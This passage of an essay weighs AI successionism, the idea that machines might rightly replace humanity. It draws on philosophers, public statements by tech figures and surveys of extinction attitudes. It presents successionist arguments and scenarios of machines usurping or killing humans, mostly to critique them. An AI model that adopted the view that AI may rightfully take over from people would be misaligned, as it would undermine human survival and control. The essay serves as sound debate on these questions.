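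Scheffler's argument concerns what humanity's survival does for people living now. Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that, apart from any such benefit, humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacity for language, moral thought, art and science. Valuing something this way gives us a reason to preserve it, but not to create as much of it as possible.

A successionist could reply that machines might have all the capacities Frick describes. But preserving a valuable thing differs from preserving a type of value. A town that replaces its medieval church with a more beautiful one still has a beautiful church, but it has destroyed the medieval one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservatism on which we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a better one. That reason has limits, since hardly anybody would refuse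 to demolish a church to make room for a hospital.

Frick's argument also doesn't determine how many people there should be. A few thousand humans in a reserve would keep the species alive, as Shiller suggests. But if machines made every important decision for them, those humans would have language and art but little influence over their own history.

### What counts as a successor

Calling AIs our successors implies that they would inherit or continue something. If an asteroid killed everyone and rats spread across the continents, the rats would not be our successors in any sense that mattered to us.

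Some people want to continue as machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label "AI successionism" hides how many people in the AI world want posthumans to take over from biological humans. They want these posthumans to be "extensions of us", for example people who have uploaded their minds to computers, rather than a separate species of AI. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that people could either be the "biological bootloader" (a small program that starts a larger one) for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "elevate people", not entities to replace them.

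Torres is right that someone can reject AI successionism and still expect biological humans to disappear. But many people care a great deal whether humans become machines or are replaced by them. A woman who uploads her mind may believe that she will wake up as software and remember her children. If she is right, she hasn't been replaced, unlike a neighbour who dies childless and leaves his house to a robot. If her upload is only a copy, she has mistaken a replacement for her own survival, and people could make the same mistake about humanity.

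Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. Surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this. Connecting a brain to a calculator isn't much better than holding the calculator, and a real merger would rewire so much of the brain that the result might not be the same person. He also expects mergers to become possible only after human partners no longer improve a machine's performance, as is already the case in chess.

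These ideas are vague, so public statements about them are hard to interpret. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took this to mean that machines should replace us, and quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying. In the post, Musk describes humanity as having served its purpose once the machines are running, but he doesn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

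*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) shows why a list of similarities can't settle who the successor is. The framework represents an AI system's history as a series of changes, such as training and copying, and tracks which of the system's features have descendants after each change. Suppose a company makes two exact copies of a system that holds a contract, then deletes the original. If nothing in the recorded structure distinguishes the copies, any rule that uses only that structure must recognise both or neither. If the contract allows only one holder, somebody has to choose on other grounds.

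Humanity's possible successors aren't identical, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But Shkrob's distinction between what continues and what people recognise as the successor is still useful. Hanson and Panickssery could agree on everything that AIs and children inherit from us, but they would still disagree about who counts as our successor, because Hanson looks mainly at culture and Panickssery at actual descent.

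A plausible standard for counting machines as our successors in the fuller sense would require more than inherited culture. The machines would also need to have experiences of their own, carry on some of what people cared about, and take over with people's agreement. Machines that learned everything from us and then killed us would not meet this standard, even if they continued our science. Moravec's mind children meet only part of the standard, since he expected them to inherit our culture but also to usurp us.

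### From a better world to a right to bring it about

Alexander imagines scientists discovering that an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals, more advanced than we are, with hopes and dreams of their own. He thinks even Page would side with humanity. In Alexander's view, beings who would kill us for our planet aren't as superior as they think, and the rights to life, liberty and property come before the question of whose civilisation is better.

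The same applies to people who act on the machines' behalf. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, even though five survivors would be a better outcome than one. If a better outcome doesn't justify killing one person, it certainly doesn't justify risking everyone's life to create happier beings who don't yet exist.

Shiller agrees that nobody should force replacement on people, but voluntary replacement is very unlikely to be complete. Suppose 99% of eight billion people choose to have no children, while the remaining 80 million have large families and double in number every 25 years. The Amish have grown faster than this. After seven doublings, or 175 years, there would be more than ten billion people. The number could be much lower, since many of the children might choose differently from their parents, but voluntary extinction needs nearly everyone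 to agree in every generation. Anyone who insists on complete replacement will therefore probably have to use pressure, if not force. Outbidding young families for land would be a form of pressure, even if every sale was voluntary.

Kulveit objects that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on the much stronger claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good. Someone could accept the first claim because of Shiller's argument and still think that a race between a few companies is a terrible way to choose humanity's heirs. Kulveit would prefer people to become wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand anything over. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would require force or trickery.

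### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, spreads because it relieves a painful conflict. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous and want to think of themselves as good people, yet they work to make it arrive sooner. Even without a disaster, the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad. Successionism lets the builders see themselves as heroes and the future as bright again. Kulveit expects such ideas to appeal most to people who work closest to advanced AI, or who know those who do.

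Kulveit argues that successionism combines familiar ideas: that humans are cruel and ruin the environment, that moral progress means caring about more kinds of beings, and that nobody can stop history. He accepts that more people relieve the tension in other ways, such as by believing that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible companies to build AI first.

The account is plausible, but it rests on a theory of how ideas spread and a collection of quotations, not on measurement. Researchers could test it by comparing people who work on frontier models with specialists in other areas of computing who know just as much about AI. If working on frontier models makes people more sympathetic to succession, their views should change after they join a leading company, whereas if sympathetic people are more likely to apply, their views should already differ from the other specialists'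 views before they start.

Kulveit acknowledges that his explanation, even if right, wouldn't make successionism false. He sets aside the question of truth for most of his essay, though he calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous". A commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about the spread of concern for AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping worries about the spread of belief in doom, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

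His account does weaken successionists' agreement as evidence. If a hundred engineers would have found the idea attractive whether or not it was true, their belief is very little reason to accept it. But their opponents have an obvious motive too. Shiller calls reluctance to accept his conclusion understandable in "creatures attached to their own existence". Since each side can attribute the other's beliefs to motive, they still have to argue about the premises directly.

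### Surveys

Reporting on the AI industry can make support for replacement seem widespread. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, describes an essay by David A. Price about technologists he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline goes further than the article, which describes some of these people as "pretty okay with" humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out, which is acceptance rather than hope. A few prominent examples also can't show how common either attitude is.

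In an early survey about extinction without any successor, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The table shows how many Americans chose the difference between 80% and 100% in different versions of the question.

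| Version of the question | Chose the difference between 80% and 100% |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people without killing them | 47% |
| People are reminded of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| If humanity survives, it will have a very long and very good future | 77% |

People probably had the billions of deaths in mind when they gave the first result, since most of those happen in the 80% case, so it doesn't show that they were indifferent to extinction. When the catastrophe only prevented births, as in Shiller's proposal, nearly half thought losing the last fifth was worse than losing the first four fifths. The high figure in the last row is harder to interpret. People may have cared about the future being good, in which case happy machines might satisfy them, or about *humanity* having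 it. A version in which conscious machines inherited the good future could distinguish between these.

In a later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about the possibility of conscious machines. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%. The median estimate that such systems would never exist was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Many people in both groups therefore think that machines could be conscious, which is the most important of Alexander's conditions, but these figures don't measure how many would want machines to replace them.

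Americans seem cautious about superhuman AI itself. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from AI, 64% said that it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Someone who wants that proof first could still be open to succession later, but not to one caused by people losing control.

Researchers' own attitudes are harder to measure, because the best-known survey of them asked mostly for predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. Respondents also judged how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, with human extinction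 given as the example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who expected happier machines to replace us, and who welcomed this, would have had to choose between calling the outcome good, as they believed, and calling it extremely bad, to match the example.
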